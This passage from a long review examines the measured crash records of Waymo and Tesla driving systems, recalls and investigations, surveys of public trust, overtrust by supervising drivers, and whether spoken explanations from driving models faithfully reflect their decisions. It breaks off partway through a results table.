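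The result from Popov and colleagues' model is only as accurate as the estimates that go into it. The model assumes that an accident can start only with a hazard outside the car, so it would not count an accident caused by the car swerving on an empty road for no reason. The result can support a decision to begin service, but crash records are still needed to check it.

### The record of driverless cars

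Waymo has the largest record. This table gives its crash figures for driverless miles through June 2026, regardless of who was at fault. The counts are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the counts. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the human benchmark.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
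|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and about 15% of the time they would have had none.

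The reduction also varies by type of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

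Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers seem to cause most of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. The driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). Among human drivers, the two are equally common. If driverless cars brake abruptly and so get hit more often, this ratio would make them look better than they are, though Jang found no sign of that.

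Waymo's staff have also published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. The latest covers 56.7 million miles, over which Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with only newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, they were still 86% and 90% lower.

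The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. Its researchers read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance variation in that count, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

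No other operator publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. The comparison covers every operator that files reports, but 79% of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. It also doesn't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

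### How far to trust the driverless record

Waymo supplies most of the data and benefits from a good result. Federal rules require the crash reports, though, and Waymo publishes their identification numbers so that others can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is good evidence that Waymo isn't simply choosing which crashes to count. But IIHS also had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and operators write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify, from those accounts, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. The model's classification matched in only seven of them, even though Jang had instructed it to use the contact points alone.

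Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Analysts point out that its cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's adjustment by area partly answers this, because the human benchmark comes from the same parts of the same cities. But it doesn't show how the cars would do in snow, in the countryside or in an unmapped city. The choice of benchmark may also matter a lot in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and crash severities.

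Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car, and that this explained about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo replies, convincingly, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars may make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they cannot explain the 82% fall in airbag crashes.

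Software updates pose a harder problem, because Waymo's record combines many versions of its policy. Waymo argues that pooling them is standard in safety research, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it reviews each release before using it. The review matters because crash data accumulate too slowly to replace it. At 4 million miles a week, a release in service for four weeks covers 16 million miles. If it caused no serious injuries, the upper bound on its serious-injury rate would be 3/16, or 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. A fault in a new release could therefore go unnoticed in the serious-injury figures for weeks.

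### Faults that crash rates miss

A car can break an important safety rule many times before anyone gets hurt, and crash rates don't count those violations. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

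Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after it had already updated their software. But most of the violations NHTSA has on record happened after the update. On 9 November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also examining incidents in Austin. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

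Here, watching worked better than crash statistics. The school district had many buses on the road and looked for one specific mistake, and a single clear case was enough to show that the cars could make that mistake. The district's records don't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many times the cars met a school bus and behaved correctly. The violations are compatible with an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but they show a danger to children that this figure doesn't reflect.

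Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways altogether. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars drove into closed construction zones on separate occasions and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for how they respond to people directing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a fix. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

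Waymo had already limited its service in bad weather because of an earlier recall in 2026. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits by 20 April as an interim measure before a permanent fix. A recall shows that a fleet with a good average safety record can still handle specific situations badly. It isn't evidence that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, who also have faults but aren't subject to recalls.

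Tesla's driverless cars have a much shorter record. The company began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October, the agency began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) cites three social media videos as evidence, lists no crashes, and puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars. The videos may justify an investigation, but they cannot show how often the cars speed.

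### Cars with a supervising driver

When a person supervises the car, its crash rate measures the policy and the driver together. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, so the car crashes once per million miles. If an update makes the mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, the car will still crash once per million miles. A low crash rate under supervision doesn't show that the policy is ready to drive alone.

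IIHS warns that supervising a driving system is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Nobody has published a comparison for supervised systems as thorough as those for Waymo, so the best public evidence about the supervised systems' faults comes from federal investigations. These show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens per mile.

The most advanced investigation concerns how Tesla's FSD handles poor visibility. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. The case covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

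Just Auto reports nine incidents that may be linked to the fault, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and six more under review. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine. Nine incidents is few among millions of cars, but Electrek reports that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes. The fault is especially serious in a supervised car, because the driver may get no warning in time to take over.

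NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, into 2.88 million Teslas, over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The Chinese news article *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (Xinhua, 2026) cites 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection on a red light.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal filings in November 2026. A report that Autopilot or FSD was on doesn't establish that it caused the crash, since the driver or another vehicle may have been at fault. The public cannot easily find out the cause because the federal records are redacted.

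## Where belief and actual safety differ

Most Americans think a human driver is safer than a driverless car, although Waymo's crash record suggests the opposite. For *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,112 adult US citizens from 1 to 5 May 2026. It asked, "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?", and the choices were a car driven by an average person or a driverless car. In other versions of the question, YouGov replaced the average person with "you", asked about meeting the car at a crosswalk, or asked about 50 years from now.

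| Which is safer? | Human-driven car | Driverless car | No difference | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ride in now, if an average person drives | 65% | 7% | 12% | 15% |
| To ride in now, if you drive | 72% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| To meet at a crosswalk now, if an average person drives | 61% | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| To ride in 50 years from now, if an average person drives | 34% | 30% | 10% | 26% |

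The 65% may well be wrong, but this survey isn't enough to show it. Showing that a belief is miscalibrated requires measuring both the belief and the rate of harm for the same system in the same conditions. YouGov's respondents were judging "a driverless car" on any American road, while the published crash rates are for Waymo cars on city streets that Waymo has mapped. Someone in Minnesota who pictured a robotaxi on an icy highway was judging a risk that nobody has measured. The belief and the measured rate must also refer to the same kind of harm, because the chance that a passenger gets hurt differs from the chance that the car hurts anyone.

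The only driverless fleet whose crash rate outsiders can calculate has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but just 7% of people chose the driverless car. If this were only because people didn't know the figures, more of them should have answered "not sure".

### Los Angeles, where belief and record nearly match

The closest pairing of a belief with a crash rate comes from Los Angeles County, where the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents between 20 February and 10 May 2026 (USC Schaeffer Center, *Rise of the Machines*, 2026). Waymo ran the only driverless ride service in the county, so a question about autonomous vehicles was in effect about one fleet. The sample is also better than most. The university recruits its panel from sampled addresses, gives a tablet to anyone without internet access and weights the answers to match the county's adults (Thomas and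 Sandlin, *LABarometer Mobility & Sustainability Tracking Report, Waves 1-6*, 2026). YouGov, by contrast, draws its respondents from people who signed up to take surveys.

Only 9% of residents rated autonomous vehicles "safe" or "very safe" from accidents or injuries, compared with 12% for Uber and Lyft, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the IIHS study found a large difference between Waymo and human drivers, with Waymo having 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. According to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), the study covered Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin, and Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

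Residents seem to trust Waymo less than its safety record warrants, though the crash study and the survey don't make quite the same comparison. IIHS used crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compared Waymo with human drivers in general, whereas residents in 2026 were comparing it with Uber and Lyft. Uber and Lyft drivers would have to crash about a third as often as other people to match Waymo's record. That seems unlikely, but IIHS didn't test it. The survey also doesn't establish why residents rated Waymo low. The researchers note that residents may distrust its technology or may worry about how other drivers will react to its cars.

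Thomas and Sandlin report that in the survey that produced the 9% figure, 77% of people think private vehicles are safe, but only 27% rated them safe from accidents or injuries. Since a change of wording moved that result by 50 points, the 9% figure doesn't mean that 91% of residents think Waymo's cars are dangerous. Comparing two kinds of transport under the same wording is much sounder than interpreting a single percentage.

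Residents also judged safety from harassment or crime, with 23% rating autonomous vehicles safe and 17% rating Uber and Lyft safe. Nearly all of that gap came from women, 21% of whom rated autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 13% for driver-operated services. A woman who takes a Waymo home at night may think it no less likely to crash than an Uber and still have good reason to feel safer in it. When pollsters ask only whether people feel "safe", the answers combine these two judgements.

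### What other polls asked

National US results also vary with the question. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, 71% expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In YouGov's May survey, 61% said they would feel somewhat or very unsafe as a passenger. Ipsos (2026) found that 36% of Americans and 49% of Europeans would not feel safe in a self-driving car.

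The share of Americans with a negative view of self-driving cars is 36%, 61% or 71%, depending on the survey. The surveys used different samples and asked different questions. Discomfort is broader than fear of a crash, since some people may just dislike being driven by a machine. Measuring a trend therefore requires comparing answers to the same question. In September 2025, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* asked 1,164 citizens how they would feel as passengers, and 25% said safe. In May 2026, 29% did. The newer survey alone has a margin of error of 3.9 points, so opinion may not have changed.

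A company's popularity is a poor guide to how safe people think its cars are. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo declined while consideration, meaning willingness to think about using it, grew faster. Bad news could have lowered the company's reputation while its service reached new cities, but the tracking data don't establish the cause.

Britons appear especially wary of driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found 73% of them uneasy, the highest share in the study. The other seven countries were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States, and 43% of people in Singapore were positive, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In* (2026). Press accounts from November 2026 disagree about what made the 73% uneasy. AutoSpies refers to driverless cars "being allowed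 on UK roads", while Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, refers to riding in one. The difference matters because someone who would never ride in a robotaxi may not object to other people doing so.

National rankings are also a poor guide to individual attitudes. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries, in which 57% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. Across the three uses of AI it covered, including driverless cars, differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

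Until very recently, nobody could have checked Londoners' beliefs about self-driving cars against the cars' record in the city. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners, conducted from 12 to 19 June. Asked about the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London "in principle", 42% opposed it and 29% supported it. When asked to choose up to three concerns, 48% chose the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations, 41% chose road danger and 39% chose technical failure.

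YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Robotaxis received London licences only in August 2026, according to AutoSpies, so in June there was no London crash rate to compare with those fears. Waymo's American record was relevant, but it came from different streets and from traffic that keeps to the right.

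### People who have taken a ride

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea of riding in one. In the Pew survey, 40% of them said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a similar gap among 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026. Of those who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not.

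People who are already comfortable with self-driving cars are more likely to choose to ride in one, so lower fear among riders doesn't show that riding reduced it. Batur and Pendyala found that about 13% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 18% among people with graduate degrees and 3% among those with some college education or an associate degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Younger people, men and the highly educated also report more comfort with self-driving cars in general.

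Even if riding never changed anyone's mind, people's choice of whether to ride could produce the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. About 7% of adults had ridden, so Batur and Pendyala would still find that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders were comfortable if a fifth of comfortable people had taken a ride and only 2.6% of the others had. Comfortable people would then be about eight times as likely to ride, which is a big difference but smaller than the one between age groups.

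Some people probably do relax after a ride. To find out how many, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group and later compare everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't. Leaving out those who refused would bring back the same problem.

Even a proven rise in comfort would not show that people had become better at judging safety, because almost every ride is uneventful, even in more dangerous cars. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, passengers trusted scripted pods more after four calm rides, although the pods were not checking for traffic.

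### Drivers who think they are better than average

One proposed cause of undertrust is that people overrate their own driving. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked American drivers online to rate how safely they drive. Most rated themselves safer than the average driver, and most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were before they would feel reasonably safe in it, buy one or allow such cars on public roads. Being safer than the average human driver would therefore not be enough for most of these drivers to accept a self-driving car.

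It is possible for most drivers to be better than average. If nine drivers each crash once per million miles and a tenth driver crashes 11 times, the average is two crashes and nine of the ten beat it. But to match the injury-crash rate that Waymo reports for its cars, a driver would need a rate less than a fifth of the human average.

Hardly anyone can tell from experience how safely they drive. By Waymo's human benchmark, an average driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once in 22 years, and about 64% of such drivers would go a decade without one. A clean record over a decade is therefore weak evidence of above-average skill, even though it feels like proof.

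Respondents' overconfidence in their own driving explains at most a small part of the beliefs in YouGov's survey, though. Seventy-two per cent thought they themselves were safer than a driverless car, and 65% thought an average person was too.

### Higher demands on machines

People may also accept less risk from a machine than from a person. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some were asked about self-driving vehicles and others about human-driven ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to accept them. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the existing one.

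By Waymo's own figures, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers when measured by injury crashes, which would meet the lower standard if it applied to those crashes. By the IIHS count of police-reportable crashes, they are about three times as safe, which falls short of the lower standard, and no fleet is close to the higher standard of 100 times as safe.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three experiments with 4,566 people in total and traced people's high safety demands to two sources, both of which proved hard to overcome. One is the better-than-average effect that Nees studied, and the other is *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to prefer a human's judgement to a machine's even when the machine does at least as well.

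These experiments measure what people would accept rather than what they believe. A person can know Waymo's crash rate exactly and still want it to be lower before getting in. Shariff and colleagues reasonably point out that people who wait for a near-perfect machine will meanwhile ride with human drivers who crash more often, but that risk doesn't make such a strict standard a factual mistake. YouGov's question about which car is *currently* safer has a factual answer, so it is better evidence of undertrust than any question about acceptance.

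### News of crashes

Most people have never ridden in a driverless car, so their beliefs rest largely on what they hear. *The effects of positive and negative information on consumers' willingness to ride in a driverless vehicle* (Anania, Rice and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more willing to ride when given favourable information than when given unfavourable information. This shows that opinion depends on which stories people hear as well as on the facts.

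People also tend to see the same crash as more severe when it involves a self-driving vehicle. Liu, Du and Xu (2019), in *Machines versus humans*, found this in five experiments in which 1,267 people read short descriptions of crashes. The effect appeared whether the crash caused an injury or a death, and whether or not the self-driving vehicle was to blame. The researchers attribute it to participants' existing feelings about these vehicles, which made the crashes more upsetting and therefore seem worse. The descriptions were brief and invented, so the size of the effect may differ for real news that people follow for days.

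Accurate reporting can also mislead readers, because crash reports seldom include how many miles the cars drove without a crash. At their present mileage and crash rate, Waymo's cars would be in two or three injury crashes every week, and a newspaper could run a true story about each one. Human drivers would have had about 15 injury crashes over the same distance, but those are too ordinary to make the news. As the fleet grows, the number of stories will rise even if the cars become somewhat safer per mile.

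### When wariness is reasonable

Some of this distrust is reasonable rather than biased. Evidence on deaths is still thin, most other evidence depends on Waymo's own data, and other operators publish no driverless mileage, so it is sensible to withhold judgement about driverless cars in general.

People also object to driverless cars for reasons other than the risk of a crash. A taxi driver can accept Waymo's safety record and still oppose the service. In YouGov's American survey, 59% listed job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as listed technical malfunctions, and 40% listed confusion over liability after accidents. Jervis reports that job losses are what Britons fear most. In the GLA's London survey, which limited people to three concerns, 25% chose job losses. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous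 transport in London?* (2026) covers road danger, accessibility, job losses and a fair transition for drivers under separate headings, and pollsters would do well to separate them too.

People can demand accountability without being mistaken about the risk. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) covers a June survey by the group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States. In the survey, 36% of respondents in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered self-driving vehicles safe, while at least 80% in each city wanted companies to report every collision to government agencies. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and that people who have ridden in a self-driving car want this just as much as those who haven't.

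Thin or self-interested evidence is a good reason to answer "not sure" when asked which car is safer, as 15% of YouGov's respondents did, but not to conclude that the average human is safer, as 65% did. Many of that 65% probably chose the kind of driver they know, which is a fair starting point for someone who has seen no figures. That choice is harder to justify for a resident of a city where Waymo has driven millions of miles.

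### Supervising a car that seldom fails

Drivers who supervise a car risk the opposite error, trusting it too much. Watching the road takes effort, and with a good system the driver almost never sees anything wrong. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and its owner drives 30 miles a day. On average, the owner's attention will be needed about once every 11 months. On the days in between, the owner could look at a phone without coming to harm, and will eventually notice this.

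Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated the effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulator did two tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engines for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low for others. People with the constant system caught only about a third of its failures, while those with the changeable one caught about four-fifths. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which suggests that drivers become complacent because other things, such as a phone, compete for their attention.

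A camera can check whether drivers are looking at the road, but not whether they are relying on the car to avoid a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automated car did not avoid. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking straight at it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent this. These drivers apparently expected the car to avoid the object.

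That experiment shows overtrust unusually clearly, because the researchers knew that the car would not stop. Showing overtrust on public roads would require knowing how often a supervised system makes mistakes that the driver has to correct, and no maker publishes thorough figures. The worst cases don't require those figures. Tesla states that its software needs active supervision, so an owner who falls asleep is relying on it to do something Tesla doesn't claim it can do. But that statement isn't enough to judge whether an owner who looks away for two seconds on an empty road is trusting the software too much.

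Pedestrians could also come to trust the cars too much. Roughly one in five of Batur and Pendyala's respondents said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to say so. That willingness may be justified for Waymo's cars, which rarely injure pedestrians, but their record comes from streets where most pedestrians still behave as if the car might not stop. If many pedestrians began stepping out in front of the cars, the past injury rate would no longer apply.

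### Trust after a failure

People do respond to failures they see. In a 2025 simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, trust in the automated car fell after it failed and then recovered fully. In another experiment, researchers set the accuracy of an automated driving system at three levels, and people's situational trust was higher when the accuracy was higher. These results show that trust doesn't depend only on personality or reputation. They also fit the vary-the-policy test, since people distinguished a better system from a worse one.

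A full recovery of trust is harder to interpret than the fall. It is justified if the developer has fixed the fault, or if the driver has learned which situation causes it and watches for that. Otherwise, trust should return slowly. Suppose a driver thinks a car is equally likely to fail once in 100 trips or once in 1,000. After one failure, the driver should put the chance of having the worse car at about 91%, and it would take about 254 trips without a failure to bring that chance back to 50%. People in a simulator study cannot take nearly that many trips, so if their trust returns completely during the study, they are probably giving too much weight to recent good driving. Or they may have started with such a firm opinion of the car that one failure should barely have changed it, in which case they overreacted to the failure.

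Drivers of the same car can, by chance, form different beliefs about its safety. If a supervised car makes an average of one dangerous mistake per 10,000 miles, about 37% of the people who drive it that far will see none, another 37% will see one, and 26% will see two or more. Those who saw several will be warier than those who saw none, and an interviewer might attribute the difference to personality.

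### Why trust follows frequent errors and misses rare ones

To see trust change within an hour, an experimenter has to use systems that make errors in that time. Three hypothetical systems that handle 70%, 80% and 90% of situations correctly would make about six, four and two errors in 20 situations, and most people would notice the difference. If one system instead made an error in one of every 10,000 situations and another in one of every 100,000, both would almost certainly make no errors in 20 situations. Participants would have no basis for telling them apart, even though the second is ten times as reliable. The laboratory result therefore can't be extended to cars that are good enough to be on the road.

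The behavior people notice in a self-driving car may have little to do with harm. Every passenger will notice if the car hesitates at each junction, but few will ever be in one when it drives past a stopped school bus.

Drivers have to learn about rare errors from other people's experience, through crash records, recall notices, the manual or the car itself. Reading about them may not be enough, because drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' cruise-control study forgot the system limits they had only read about.

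## Explanations in words

A car can explain its actions during the drive by voice or text. A message such as "Braking because a child is crossing" combines an action, which a passenger can feel, with a reason, which a passenger usually cannot check. Such a message could provide the missing information about how a learned policy reached its decision, but only if it is a *faithful explanation*, one that states what actually produced the decision. An explanation can be plausible, and even describe the scene correctly, without being faithful.

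### Where the words come from

The simplest way to generate explanations is with rules. If the car brakes while a pedestrian is in its path, a program fills in a template about braking for a pedestrian. The explanation is faithful when hand-written rules also drive the car, because the program can report the rule that applied. With a learned policy, the program has to infer the reason from the car's action and surroundings, and may get it wrong. If the policy brakes for a shadow while someone happens to be crossing, the passenger is told that the car braked for the pedestrian, which hides the policy's mistake.

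Another method fits a separate model to driving data. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) uses decision trees, which predict an action by checking a series of conditions in the scene, such as whether the vehicle ahead has stopped. A program compares the tree's predicted action with the correct one recorded in the simulator. If they match, the program takes the most important conditions on the tree's path to that action and puts them into a sentence. If they differ, it uses rules and the simulator's record of the scene instead.

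That check confirms that the decision tree and the policy choose the same action, but not that they choose it for the same reason. Suppose a car stops at a red light behind a cyclist who has also stopped. The policy may have responded to the light, while the tree responded to the cyclist. Because both chose to stop, the program accepts the tree's answer, and the passenger hears that the car stopped for the cyclist.

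The newest method is to have the driving model generate its own explanation. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes in the scene $x$, which includes camera images and the car's recent motion, and generates a text $c$ and then a trajectory $a$:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x).$$

The trajectory can depend on both the generated text and the images, so the network may learn to steer from the images and ignore the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other models that produce text and trajectory from the same visual features without using the text to choose the trajectory, so the text can only explain the action after the fact.

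Other developers use the text to help plan the car's movements. The model in *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) first drafts a list of manoeuvres, then reasons about what would happen if the car carried them out, and corrects the list before it generates a trajectory. This made trajectories up to 17.6% more accurate. However, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that is faithful. Writing a text can help a network drive better even if the text misdescribes how the network chose its actions.

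### Vague, specific and wrong

Omeiza and colleagues tested their explanations on 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator at the University of Oxford. Each person took three rides of about four minutes. The researchers told them that each ride would be in a different vehicle, which would explain its decisions aloud.

On one ride the explanations were vague, with every traffic light described as a "traffic sign", every pedestrian as a "road user" and everything else that moved as a "vehicle". On the other two rides they were specific. On one of these, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong (about 5%), because a car was described as a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, with errors such as pedestrians described as cyclists and a green light as switched off. The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on all three rides.

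After each ride, passengers answered the three perceived-safety questions from the Autonomous Vehicle Acceptance Model, along with questions about anxiety and wanting to take control. During the ride they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
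| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt significantly less safe and more anxious when 50% of the specific explanations were wrong than when 5% were. Their wish to take control did not differ significantly between those two rides, but it was significantly stronger with 50% errors than with vague explanations.

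The paper's abstract states that vague explanations "led to lower feelings of safety", but the results don't support this. Perceived safety after the vague ride was only 0.04 points below the rating for specific explanations with 5% errors, and the difference was not significant. It was 1.03 points above the rating for specific explanations with 50% errors, but that difference was not significant either. The gap of 1.07 points between the two specific rides was significant, so the study was probably too small to give a firm answer about gaps of this size. Each kind of explanation also had its own route through the simulated town, which may have affected the ratings.

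After the ride with vague explanations, one passenger wrote that the general words made the vehicle seem to understand its surroundings better, because they were correct. Others found the explanations unintelligible or badly timed. After the ride with 50% errors, 25 of the 39 passengers called the explanations implausible. One of them felt slightly anxious on hearing a pedestrian called a cyclist, but added, "nevertheless, I felt safe in the vehicle".

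### Whether the passengers were right to worry

If the wrong words came from the same perception that steers the car, they were a serious warning. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict the wrong speed, and one that mistakes a green light for a broken one may handle the junction badly. A rider who waits for crashes may need decades to tell two cars apart, but four minutes, or 24 messages, are enough to distinguish a system that mislabels 5% of what it describes from one that mislabels half. At a 5% error rate, the chance of 12 or more errors in 24 messages is below one in a billion.

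In this experiment, however, the researchers had edited the errors into the explanations, and the driving did not depend on them, so the passengers' worry about these rides was mistaken. Feeling less safe was still reasonable, because they had been told that the vehicle was explaining its own decisions and had no way to discover that the explanations and the driving had separate sources.

On a real road, the right response to a wrong explanation depends on how the car produces it. If it comes from a separate explainer, the error may show only that the explainer is poor, but if the explanation faithfully reflects the policy, the error reveals a fault in the policy itself. Passengers cannot tell which is the case just by hearing the explanation.

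The study also can't show whether vague explanations cause overtrust, because none of its rides with vague explanations had a fixed error rate. The paper calls the number of errors behind these explanations "undefined" in one place and lists it as zero in another. A complete design would have four rides, testing vague and specific explanations at both 5% and 50% errors. In the study, specific explanations separated the ratings of the two cars by about a point. Vague explanations would probably keep ratings near 4.9 at both error rates, because they hide the errors. If so, specific explanations would do better on the good-policy/bad-policy test, provided that the car with worse perception also drove worse.

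### Bad reasons for good driving

A larger experiment found that wrong explanations also change what people think of the driving. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed simulated drives to 232 people online. Everyone saw each of nine scenes three times. The driving was correct and identical each time, but the explanation changed. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was that it was braking for a pedestrian, the second was that it was braking for a cyclist, and the third was that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

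| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

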